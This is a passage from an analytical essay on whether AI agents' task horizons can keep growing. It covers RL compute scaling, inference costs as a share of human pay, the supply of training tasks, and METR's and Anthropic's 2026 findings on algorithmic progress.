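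The same arithmetic suggests that training could reach long tasks by starting with shorter ones. RL on the 100-step task would fail at first, because the model would have no successes to learn from. But the base model would complete a 10-step task 35% of the time, which is close to the most informative pass rate. Once training on such tasks has raised the success rate of each step to 99%, RL on the 100-step task becomes feasible too. This assumes that long tasks consist of steps that also occur in short ones and that one mistake does not make the next more likely, but neither condition holds very well in real projects.

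The chess models give some reason to doubt that scaling RL can sustain the growth of task horizons. RL taught them to consider more candidate moves and to choose better among them, but hardly to look further ahead. Even after RL, they struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. These are tiny models that learned from reasoning examples of limited depth, and frontier agents clearly can carry out long plans. Still, the experiment is one of the few that distinguish between improving individual steps and planning further ahead.

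None of these studies trains models on tasks close to the longest ones on METR's chart. A standard ScaleRL attempt is limited to about 14,000 tokens and ends with one answer. The model never has to run a command, read the result and revise its plan, and Khatri and colleagues leave that kind of training to future work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), which derives rules for dividing compute among attempts, finds that returns depend on the match between the base model and the training problems. It is therefore risky to apply numbers from mathematics to software projects, even if the curves have the same general S-shape.

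A ceiling in a ScaleRL run is limited evidence about the trend in time horizons, because the model and the problems stay fixed during each run, whereas frontier developers keep changing both. Time horizons could keep growing even if every run levelled off, provided that runs with each new model or set of tasks followed a higher performance curve. How long that can continue depends on training budgets and the supply of suitable tasks.

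Repeating the 100,000 GPU-hour run on long tasks would take at least 7 million GPU-hours, assuming the same number of attempts and Ord's guess of a million tokens per attempt. This estimate excludes the time spent running the software that the agent is working on.

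## Whether longer tasks are becoming less affordable

An agent that can finish a week's programming has limited practical use if running it costs more than paying a person for the week. METR's headline trend doesn't account for cost, so horizons could have grown partly because more money was spent running newer models on each task. That kind of growth would hit a limit as spending approached the price of human labour, however well RL worked.

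Toby Ord found signs in a 2025 METR chart that longer tasks are becoming less affordable. A later reanalysis of METR's individual runs provides better evidence, most of it against this conclusion. The cost per task has grown only about as fast as task length, and successful runs by frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would be paid for the same work. The evidence is weakest for very long tasks and for tasks where extra spending keeps improving the result.

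### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) notes that over seven years, models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset much of the added cost, but METR's task-horizon trend does not show whether they offset all of it.

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the time a human takes to do that task. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $10 on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $5, even if it finishes in 15 minutes.

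For this figure, Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots the horizon each model reaches against the most that can be spent on any one task. METR had run each model with a fixed token budget and then calculated how it would have done with smaller budgets, counting any run still unfinished at the smaller budget as a failure. METR's total spending on each model would not work as the figure, because METR runs a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer, so the total may be many times what the result required.

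Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. On such a line, twice the money pays for a task twice as long. Human software engineers follow one at about $120 an hour. The models' curves start steep and then flatten.

Ord marked two points on each curve. At the first, which he calls the sweet spot, the model's hourly cost is lowest. If *h*(*c*) is the horizon reached with a budget of *c*, this is where *c*/*h*(*c*) is smallest, which means that

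$$\frac{d\log h}{d\log c} = 1$$

Ord identifies two points on the curve of horizon against spending. At the first, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%, and the gain shrinks as the budget grows beyond that. The second is the saturation point, where the slope has fallen to one tenth, so spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that one tenth is an arbitrary choice, but METR's published horizons come from this flat part of the curve.

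At their cheapest points, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, so its budget per task grew about 25 times, from about $10 to $240, while the tasks became less than three times as long.

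Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the cheapest point and the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that unsustainable spending is driving part of METR's trend, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind it.

The highest figures are all for OpenAI's reasoning models, and METR had approximated the prices of two of them, o3 and GPT-5, using those of o1, a particularly expensive model. Without o3 and GPT-5, the upward trend in hourly cost mostly disappears. Ord was puzzled by how much more OpenAI's models seemed to cost than those from Anthropic and xAI. He suggested that their true costs could be several times lower, and advised against relying on the comparison with human pay. A later METR chart, which measures spending in tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap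 between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest.

### Larger tasks and larger shares of human pay

The cost of a task can rise because the task is larger or because the agent spends more relative to what a person would cost. Ryan Greenblatt separated these explanations in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. They can be distinguished by the cost ratio, which is the inference cost of a task divided by the human cost.

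Suppose an old model can do two-hour tasks for $6 each, and a person earns $120 an hour. Two invented successors both reach 16 hours:

| Model | 50% horizon | Human cost of such a task | Model's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 hours | $240 | $6 | 2.5% |
| Successor A | 16 hours | $1,920 | $48 | 2.5% |
| Successor B | 16 hours | $1,920 | $960 | 50% |

The two successors would look equally good on a chart of time horizons. Successor A costs eight times as much per task as the old model because the task is eight times as long, and its developer could repeat the improvement indefinitely without making the agent uncompetitive. Successor B's improvement used up most of the difference between AI and human costs. Another eightfold gain in time horizon achieved the same way would raise its cost to ten times that of a human (a cost ratio of 1,000%). At the recent pace of METR's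 trend, that gain would take less than a year.

Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for the kind of gain that Successor B represents. Under this definition, an agent that takes more steps because the project is bigger is no more wasteful than a person who takes more hours.

By definition, the cost ratio at the frontier rises only if the cost of a task at the horizon doubles faster than the horizon does. If both double every 3.6 months, that cost grows about tenfold a year and the ratio does not change.

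Greenblatt expected the cost of using a model to rise at first in proportion to task length, as the cost of paying a person does, and returns to worsen beyond some length. Better models would mainly increase the length at which returns start to worsen. The charts in the article illustrate this with invented data, so they are not evidence that it happened. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but thought that some advances, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on much higher spending relative to human cost.

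### Cost ratios in METR's run data

METR publishes data on individual runs, including token counts for most of them, which allows a direct test. A 2026 reanalysis multiplied each run's token count by the model's price and divided the result by METR's figure for the human cost of the task. For each model, it then took the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks whose length was within roughly a quarter of the model's 50% horizon.

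The ratio of AI cost to human cost was about 3% for current frontier models, or $3.60 per hour of human work for a person paid $120 an hour. It had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The trend looked similar with a narrower or wider range of task lengths. It was also flat at the 80% horizon, although o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive there.

A few expensive successes on tasks much longer than a model's horizon can raise that horizon, so looking only at tasks near it could miss the source of the growth. The reanalysis therefore compared successful runs across all task lengths above a minute and a half. Cost ratios fell as tasks got longer, which makes it unlikely that very expensive successes were driving the trend. This doesn't show that models are more efficient on long tasks, since they probably succeed mainly on the cheaper ones.

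A further test asked how fast horizons would have grown if users had refused to pay more than a set fraction of human cost. One logistic curve gave the chance that a model passes a task of a given length, and another gave the chance that a pass costs less than the limit. The affordable 50% horizon is the longest task for which

$$P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{within the limit} \mid \text{pass}) \geq 0.5$$

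If a model passes 60% of one-hour tasks and 90% of those passes are cheap enough, it passes 54% of the tasks affordably, so one hour is within its affordable horizon. If only 70% of the passes were cheap enough, that share would be 42%, and one hour would be too long.

The test used two curves because, as tasks get longer, the chance of passing falls but the chance that a pass is within the limit rises.

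Since 2024, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether its cost was capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost, or not capped at all. At 80% reliability, the doubling time was 2.8 to 3.1 months. If human work costs $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour the task would take a human.

Limiting cost relative to human pay shortens the horizon at any given date. For a model with a median cost ratio of 3%, nearly half of the successes near its horizon would exceed the tightest limit. But the affordable horizon has grown just as quickly as the unrestricted one, which would be very hard to explain if higher spending relative to human pay had caused the growth. Some models drop out under the tighter limits, so those doubling times are based on fewer models.

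The low cost ratio also leaves room to spend more. Greenblatt guesses that in some fields where answers are easy to check, an eightfold increase in inference compute might double the horizon once a model is past the range where it grows in proportion to compute. Each doubling would then raise the cost ratio fourfold, because the human cost would only double. Starting from 3%, the agent would cost as much as a person after about two and a half doublings, a gain equal to about nine months of growth at the current pace. This gain could happen only once, and it would add to the growth METR has measured, most of which did not depend on raising the cost ratio.

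### Why a budget limit overstates the hourly cost

Ord and the reanalysis used METR data on some of the same models and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because of how Ord calculated hourly cost. He divided the maximum budget for any task in the suite by the 50% horizon, but these two numbers describe tasks of different lengths.

METR fits one curve to the whole suite, so solving eight-hour tasks raises a model's measured horizon even when that horizon is only two hours. The model therefore reaches its full horizon only if its budget is large enough for the eight-hour tasks it can solve.

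Suppose a model always spends $4 per hour of human work, so a two-hour task costs $8 and an eight-hour task costs $32. If its measured horizon reaches two hours only when its occasional successes on eight-hour tasks are included, the budget per task must be at least $32. Dividing that budget by the two-hour horizon gives $16 per hour, four times the hourly rate the model spends on every task.

The same thing happens with GPT-5 in METR's data. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when the budget was more than $10 per task. Above $10, successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours accounted for most of the rise in its horizon from about two hours towards three and a half.

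In the reanalysis, applying a version of Ord's method to many models gave hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. If the method overstated every model's cost by the same factor, the trend would be unaffected, but the factor varies so much that an apparent rise in hourly cost could come entirely from the method.

Ord's curves correctly show that the last part of a model's horizon is expensive to reach. With a spending limit of $10 per task, GPT-5 fails some of the longest tasks it could otherwise complete. But a budget is a maximum, and most runs cost much less, so the curves don't show that ordinary two-hour tasks cost $120 an hour.

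### How far off the 3% could be

The figure covers only tasks that a model solved, and these may be unusually cheap. For example, a person might charge $600 for each of ten five-hour tasks, while a model solves five of them for $15 each and fails the rest. The model's cost ratio among successes would be 2.5%, but that ratio doesn't show what the other five would cost to solve. The next model might solve those too, but at $300 each.

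This is a serious objection to using 3% as the cost of automating all work of a given length, but a weaker one to the flat trend, because each new frontier model has to solve tasks that its predecessors failed. If those tasks cost an ever larger share of human pay, the ratio near the newer models' horizons should have risen. The affordable horizon largely avoids the problem because it treats overly expensive successes the same as failures.

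Including failed runs raised the median cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but changed it little for most other models. This may reconcile the two analyses. The first reasoning models were expensive for what they could do, as one would expect if most of their early benchmark gains came from longer reasoning. Ord's chart gave that generation a lot of weight and priced two later models as if they belonged to it. More recent models reached longer horizons at a lower cost relative to what they could do.

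The prices are also approximate. METR's data give one token count per run and don't separate the tokens a model reads from the tokens it writes, although written tokens cost several times more. The reanalysis used the simple average of the two prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was $18 per million tokens, the average of $6 and $30. If an agent read nine tokens for every one it wrote, the average would be $8.40. Buying directly from Anthropic, at $3 and $15, would reduce that to $4.20.

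An error of this size affects the exact ratio, but it could hide an upward trend only if it changed steadily from older models to newer ones. A comparison with the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs suggested that the approximation was reasonable. METR also ran different models in different scaffolds, which affects how many tokens they use, but this would have to change costs several-fold to noticeably affect the trend.

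The estimates of human time may be the larger source of error in the ratio. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January suite. If it overestimated the human time for a long task by a factor of four, a ratio of 3% should be 12%. If the overestimate grew with task length, the ratio would look flat when it was rising.

The choice of person to compare the agent with matters even more. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on METR's own software issues, so an agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer with the same hourly pay. This comparison isn't evidence about the trend, but it shows that the 3% figure could overstate what a company would save by replacing its own experienced staff.

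The reanalysis used the January suite, but Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. At $120 an hour, a person would charge $3,240 for 27 hours. If a successful run still cost 3% of the human price, it would cost about $97. Costs for runs on the new tasks would be the most useful addition to this evidence, because any worsening of returns should appear first on the longest tasks.

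### What failed attempts add to the price

At a 50% horizon, half of the attempts fail, and the failed attempts also cost money. In a July review of capability metrics, METR (2026) describes cost-of-pass, a measure that Erol and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the cost of one attempt by the chance of success, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer if the user keeps trying. If each attempt costs 3% of human pay, a success at the 50% horizon costs 6% on average.

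The same calculation gives a rough limit for longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, so that its success rate halves with every additional horizon of length. If *r* is the cost ratio of one attempt, *t* the length of the task and *h* the 50% horizon, the cost ratio per success is

$$r \times 2^{t/h}$$

| Task length | Chance of success per attempt | Cost per success, as a share of human cost |
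|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 50% | 6% |
| 2 horizons | 25% | 12% |
| 3 horizons | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 horizons | 3% | 96% |

On these assumptions, the agent would be cheaper than a person on tasks up to about five times its horizon.

Real agents fall well short of this, because their failures are not independent. METR found that on tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results.

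Finding out which attempts failed also costs money. If a person paid the same rate spends ten minutes checking the result of a two-hour task, the check costs 8% as much as having a person do the task, which is more than the agent's work costs. Low inference costs therefore matter most where a program can check the result.

### Tasks where more spending keeps helping

METR's time-horizon tasks are scored pass or fail, so further spending is unnecessary once an agent has passed. Much research and engineering work has no such endpoint. For example, a program can always be made a little faster. On such work, an agent can be much cheaper than a person at first and more expensive later.

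In a July post on optimization tasks, METR (2026) measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Answers from two frequent contributors implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then started agents from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and gave them continuous access to four machines with H100 graphics processors.

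When METR retested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no improvement. Their apparent gains were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. A $3,000 horizon means that an agent is better value than a contributor for the first $3,000 spent, which would pay for 20 hours of the contributor's time.

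These results are preliminary, and METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments. A more efficient setup would let the agents achieve the same results for less money, but METR doubts that it would change the expenditure horizons much, because the agents' progress had nearly stopped. Newer models clearly did better than older ones, so the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents is rising, but it is still small compared with what people have spent on the problem.

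Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs. A cost ratio based only on tokens, like the 3% figure, omits them. People also need to run experiments, so including those costs would not always shift the comparison in the person's favour, but tokens may be only a small part of the total cost of long machine-learning tasks.

METR also explains that the exact budget matters little to its ordinary time horizons if an agent stops improving while it is still far cheaper than a person. If the agent is still improving when its costs approach human pay, its horizon depends on how much the tester is willing to spend. The reanalysis suggests that on METR's software tasks, agents have mostly stopped improving while still far cheaper than people. On open-ended tasks, agents' returns can fall behind people's at quite modest budgets, as they did on NanoGPT.

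### Falling prices for the same capability

A new ability that is too expensive at first usually doesn't stay that way. Epoch AI objects that every model in Ord's cost analysis was among the best available when it came out. The analysis therefore cannot show how cheaply a later model can do the same work.

In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost of reaching the same FrontierMath score fell about threefold in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, or about fivefold a year, even though GPT-5.2 costs more per token.

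The cost of completing a given task is falling for several reasons. Smaller models learn to match larger ones, partly by training on the larger models' reasoning, a technique called distillation. Models also learn to reason in fewer words, and better software and new chips reduce the cost of each token.

Epoch AI gives an example in which the first AI able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model can do so only at a cost of $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the fast end of Epoch AI's range, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

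*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2026), quoted in METR's review, found that a fixed level of capability gets dramatically cheaper over time while frontier performance keeps getting more expensive. If the cost ratio at the frontier is constant, both happen at once: last year's one-hour task now costs a fraction of what it did, and this year's ten-hour task costs about as much as ten one-hour tasks did last year.

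Price declines would matter most if Ord is right about longer tasks. Suppose the first agent to complete month-long projects costs ten times as much as a person. If its price falls tenfold a year, it costs the same as the person after one year. If its price falls fivefold a year, this takes about 17 months.

A constant delay would not change the doubling time of affordable horizons. A growing delay would. Suppose the cost ratio of the best new agents has passed 100% and keeps rising by a factor *g* each year, while the price of any given capability falls by a factor *f*. If horizons at the frontier double every *d* months, affordable horizons double every

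$$d\left(1 + \frac{\log g}{\log f}\right)$$

months. If *g* is 3 and *f* is 10, each year's new horizons wait almost half a year longer than the last year's to become affordable. A doubling time of 3.6 months then becomes 5.3. With *f* at 5 it becomes 6.1, still slightly faster than the seven months of the long-run trend.

These price declines were measured on benchmarks, and Epoch AI gives reasons to expect smaller declines on real agentic work. Distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A model below a certain size probably also cannot be a capable general agent, however it is trained. If the cost of day-long software projects fell only threefold a year while the cost ratio at the frontier tripled, affordable horizons would double every 7.2 months, half as fast as the horizons on METR's chart.

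## How much further RL spending can grow, and what else drives progress

On METR's software tasks, horizons can still grow a lot before running costs limit them, but training budgets may limit them sooner. Developers could increase RL compute very quickly in 2024 and 2025 because RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. That stage is over or nearly over, and once it ends, RL compute can grow only about as fast as a developer's total training compute.

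How much this slows the trend depends on how much of the trend came from larger RL runs. Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that much of its progress came from better methods, and METR thinks much of the latest speed-up comes from work done by AI. But METR relied largely on evidence that Anthropic has not let it publish.

### Why the early increases were nearly free

Let *r* be RL compute divided by pretraining compute, so that the two together cost 1 + *r* times as much as pretraining alone. Raising RL compute tenfold then multiplies the total by

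$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total relative to pretraining | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8× |
| 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5× |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 11 to 101 | 9.2× |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. If the numbers are about right, OpenAI paid 9% more for training and got the same benefit as tripling the tokens in every answer. The third row is much less attractive because training costs 5.5 times as much for the same benefit.

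Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had scaled up RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. Nobody can pay for that, so past growth in RL compute is a bad guide to future growth.

A developer could also move compute from pretraining to RL. If the two start with equal shares, this can at most double RL compute, and doubling it would leave no compute for pretraining. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for RL was well below half at every budget they reported.

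Once RL has caught up, its growth depends on the growth of total training compute, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year in May 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. OpenAI achieved a tenfold increase in about four months, between o1 and o3.

If doubling the time horizon took ten times the RL compute and nothing else helped, growing that compute fourfold a year would double horizons every 20 months. If a doubling took only twice the compute, horizons would double every six months. Keeping up the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months would require RL methods to become about 2.5 times more efficient each year in the twofold case, which seems quite achievable, and roughly 500 times more efficient each year in the tenfold case, which does not seem achievable.

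### What developers have disclosed about RL's share

Few developers say how much compute they spend on RL. The public figures cover a range of more than 10,000 to 1:

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from the technical report |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
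| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Ord's reading of a launch chart |

The two smallest figures are weak evidence about frontier models. Microsoft and Nvidia trained the models behind them on worked examples from stronger reasoning models before starting RL, so RL had less to add than it does at the frontier.

The DeepSeek figures are more useful, but they differ. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, from a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the run would have cost about $200,000. Ege Erdil had estimated for Epoch AI that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, and GPU time doesn't directly measure arithmetic operations, but a fivefold difference between such closely related models suggests that outside estimates of RL compute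 are imprecise.

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. OpenAI's tenfold increase in RL compute for o3 is consistent with his account.

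Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the first frontier model with a public sign that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. xAI's launch video included a chart with bars of about equal size for the two. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

AI companies have the relevant numbers for 2026 internally. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the information Anthropic showed it, which includes metrics on RL and the training compute used in each domain. Anthropic's public figure covers all training and does not separate out RL.

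### Checking Epoch AI's forecast

In its May 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year if developers kept increasing it tenfold every few months. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

Epoch AI estimated how much further RL compute could grow from limited evidence. Two models had used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations for RL, while the largest training runs had passed 10<sup>26</sup>. That left room for at most three more tenfold increases, and probably fewer, since o1 and o3 may have used more RL than either of the two models. With a tenfold increase every three to five months, RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026.

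The forecast about compute held up well. xAI's chart appeared about two months later, and Ord's estimate for the other developers fits the predicted timing. The suggested slowdown has not appeared in METR's data, where horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026.

Epoch AI had noted that most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from better data or algorithms, in which case the models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. Alternatively, the slowdown in RL compute may have come later than expected, because developers other than xAI could still increase it cheaply in early 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart without knowing those developers' RL budgets.

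xAI's own results are some evidence that RL compute was not the deciding factor. If it were, the first developer to match its pretraining budget with RL should have taken a clear lead. Instead, a commenter on a forum copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* describes Grok 3 as widely believed to be a case of pouring in compute to make up for inefficient methods, and treats Grok 4 in the same way.

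### The supply of tasks

RL also needs tasks, each with a grader that a model can't easily fool. Epoch AI warned that suitable problems are limited, and that finding, writing or generating enough varied ones might be hard. Performance approaches a ceiling when a model keeps training on a fixed set of problems. A developer may therefore have enough chips for a larger run but too few useful problems to train on.

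As tasks get longer, the same number of training tokens covers fewer problems. If R1's 2 trillion tokens went to attempts of 12,000 tokens, with 16 attempts each time a problem came up, training would have covered roughly 10 million problems, counting repeats. With attempts of a million tokens, Ord's guess for the longest software tasks o3 could manage, the same total would cover only about 125,000.

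It therefore takes far fewer long tasks to use up a compute budget, but each one costs more to make. Suppose a person who earns $120 an hour has to work through an eight-hour task once to confirm that it is possible and that the grader works. Making the task then costs $960. At R1's estimated price of 50 cents per million tokens, 16 attempts of a million tokens each would cost $8. The model would have to repeat those 16 attempts 120 times before the compute cost as much as making the task.

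On the same assumptions, a $100 million RL run that used each task 100 times would need 125,000 tasks, which would cost $120 million. A larger model costs more per token, which would lower the number of tasks and their share of the budget. But the example suggests that tasks can cost about as much as chips, and the labor to build them doesn't get cheaper with each new generation of hardware.

Developers can avoid much of this cost by building tasks automatically. For instance, they can delete a feature from working software, have a model restore it, and grade the result with the existing tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists creating datasets among the parts of AI research that models can already do. If models can also build good long tasks and check them, the supply of tasks could grow with compute. But automatically built tasks may resemble each other or reward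 something slightly different from what the developer wants, and a model trained on such tasks would improve less on real projects.

Finding out which tasks help also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI pointed out that a developer may need many parallel experiments to choose problems, graders and methods, and the compute figure for the final run doesn't include them. In total, an RL programme could use several times as much compute as the RL stage of the model it produces.

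### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, says that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

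The chip industry had passed that scale some time before. Epoch AI put the largest training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in May 2025. If the largest affordable run has kept growing fourfold a year since then, it was about nine times as large by December 2026.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models used well under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs and that outsiders have generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figure may not be typical of the industry.

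backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the total covers RL as well as pretraining. The total therefore limits how much RL these models can have had. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guesses that the models below the limit include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

If that guess is right, we can roughly estimate how much extra RL compute the recent growth in horizons needed. Epoch AI suggested using R1 as a baseline for o1, which would mean about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations of RL for o1 and ten times that for o3. Even if Anthropic had spent all 10<sup>26</sup> operations on RL, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had at most 17 times as much RL compute as o3. Its horizon was about three doublings longer, ignoring changes in METR's tasks, so each doubling would have taken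 at most 2.6 times as much RL compute. If o1's RL run was five times smaller, closer to R1-Zero's, the limit rises to 4.4 times.

Each step in this estimate is shaky, and it compares models from different companies. But the result is far below the factor of 55 you get from o3 and GPT-5 by assuming all the gains came from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Something other than RL compute must have contributed a lot, whether better RL methods, pretraining or data.

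Kaplan's data also show that much of the improvement happened after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before RL begins. Radar Digital reports that this loss was nearly the same for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the October 2024 version (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

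For comparison, Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its own index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, and by 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Anthropic's seven-point gain from 3.6 to 3.7 took about four months and would have taken more than a year at the slower rate. Part of that gain required longer answers, as Ord showed for the same two models. The AECI scores also come from tests run under different settings.

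This evidence supports RL as a cause of the speed-up but weakens the case that RL *compute* was the cause. Teaching a model to reason through RL was an algorithmic advance, and at first it took almost no compute. It can therefore be true both that algorithmic progress dominated and that RL caused the speed-up. If so, a slowdown in RL spending matters less than it would if each gain had required a larger run.

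According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capabilities have not accelerated to match, and researchers have not agreed on why. Loss may be a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Or gains from RL may have shrunk just as pretraining began to improve again, so that the overall trend hides the kind of slowdown Ord expected.

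### How fast methods improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year. Epoch AI calculated this by combining the capability trend with estimates of training compute, and separating the gains due to more compute from those due to better software.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, between 16-fold and 60-fold. It covers only the most compute-efficient model to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and it includes gains from post-training. It cites an earlier estimate of about threefold for pretraining between 2012 and 2023.

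If training compute also grows fourfold a year, each of these estimates implies a different split between methods and compute:

| Yearly reduction in compute for the same capability | Share of progress from methods |
|---|---|
| 3× | 44% |
| 6× | 56% |
| 16× | 67% |
| 60× | 75% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale. At Epoch AI's rate, better methods contribute slightly more than extra compute, so Kaplan's word "dominated" would be a little strong for the industry as a whole. It would be fair for a company whose training runs grew more slowly than fourfold.

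The two highest rates are probably too high for the frontier. The same forum commenter objects that these rates are high mainly because they include Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for what they could do. A later model can easily match an inefficient one with far less compute. Catching up is also easier than advancing, since the developer knows the target is reachable and can often train on another model's output.

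None of these rates measures progress in RL specifically. Halving the compute needed for pretraining doesn't directly reduce the compute needed for an RL run on day-long tasks, where most of the compute is used to generate attempts. The milder case above needs a 2.5-fold improvement each year, which is lower than any of the four rates, but nobody has published a measurement of how fast RL on long software tasks is improving in efficiency.

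### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR looked inside Anthropic, a frontier developer, for the source of recent progress. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied the company's internal benchmark and training data and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and tokens.

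Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is now twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast.

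METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research might account for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. METR had no decisive evidence of how much AI contributed, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some employees put AI's speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on its own.

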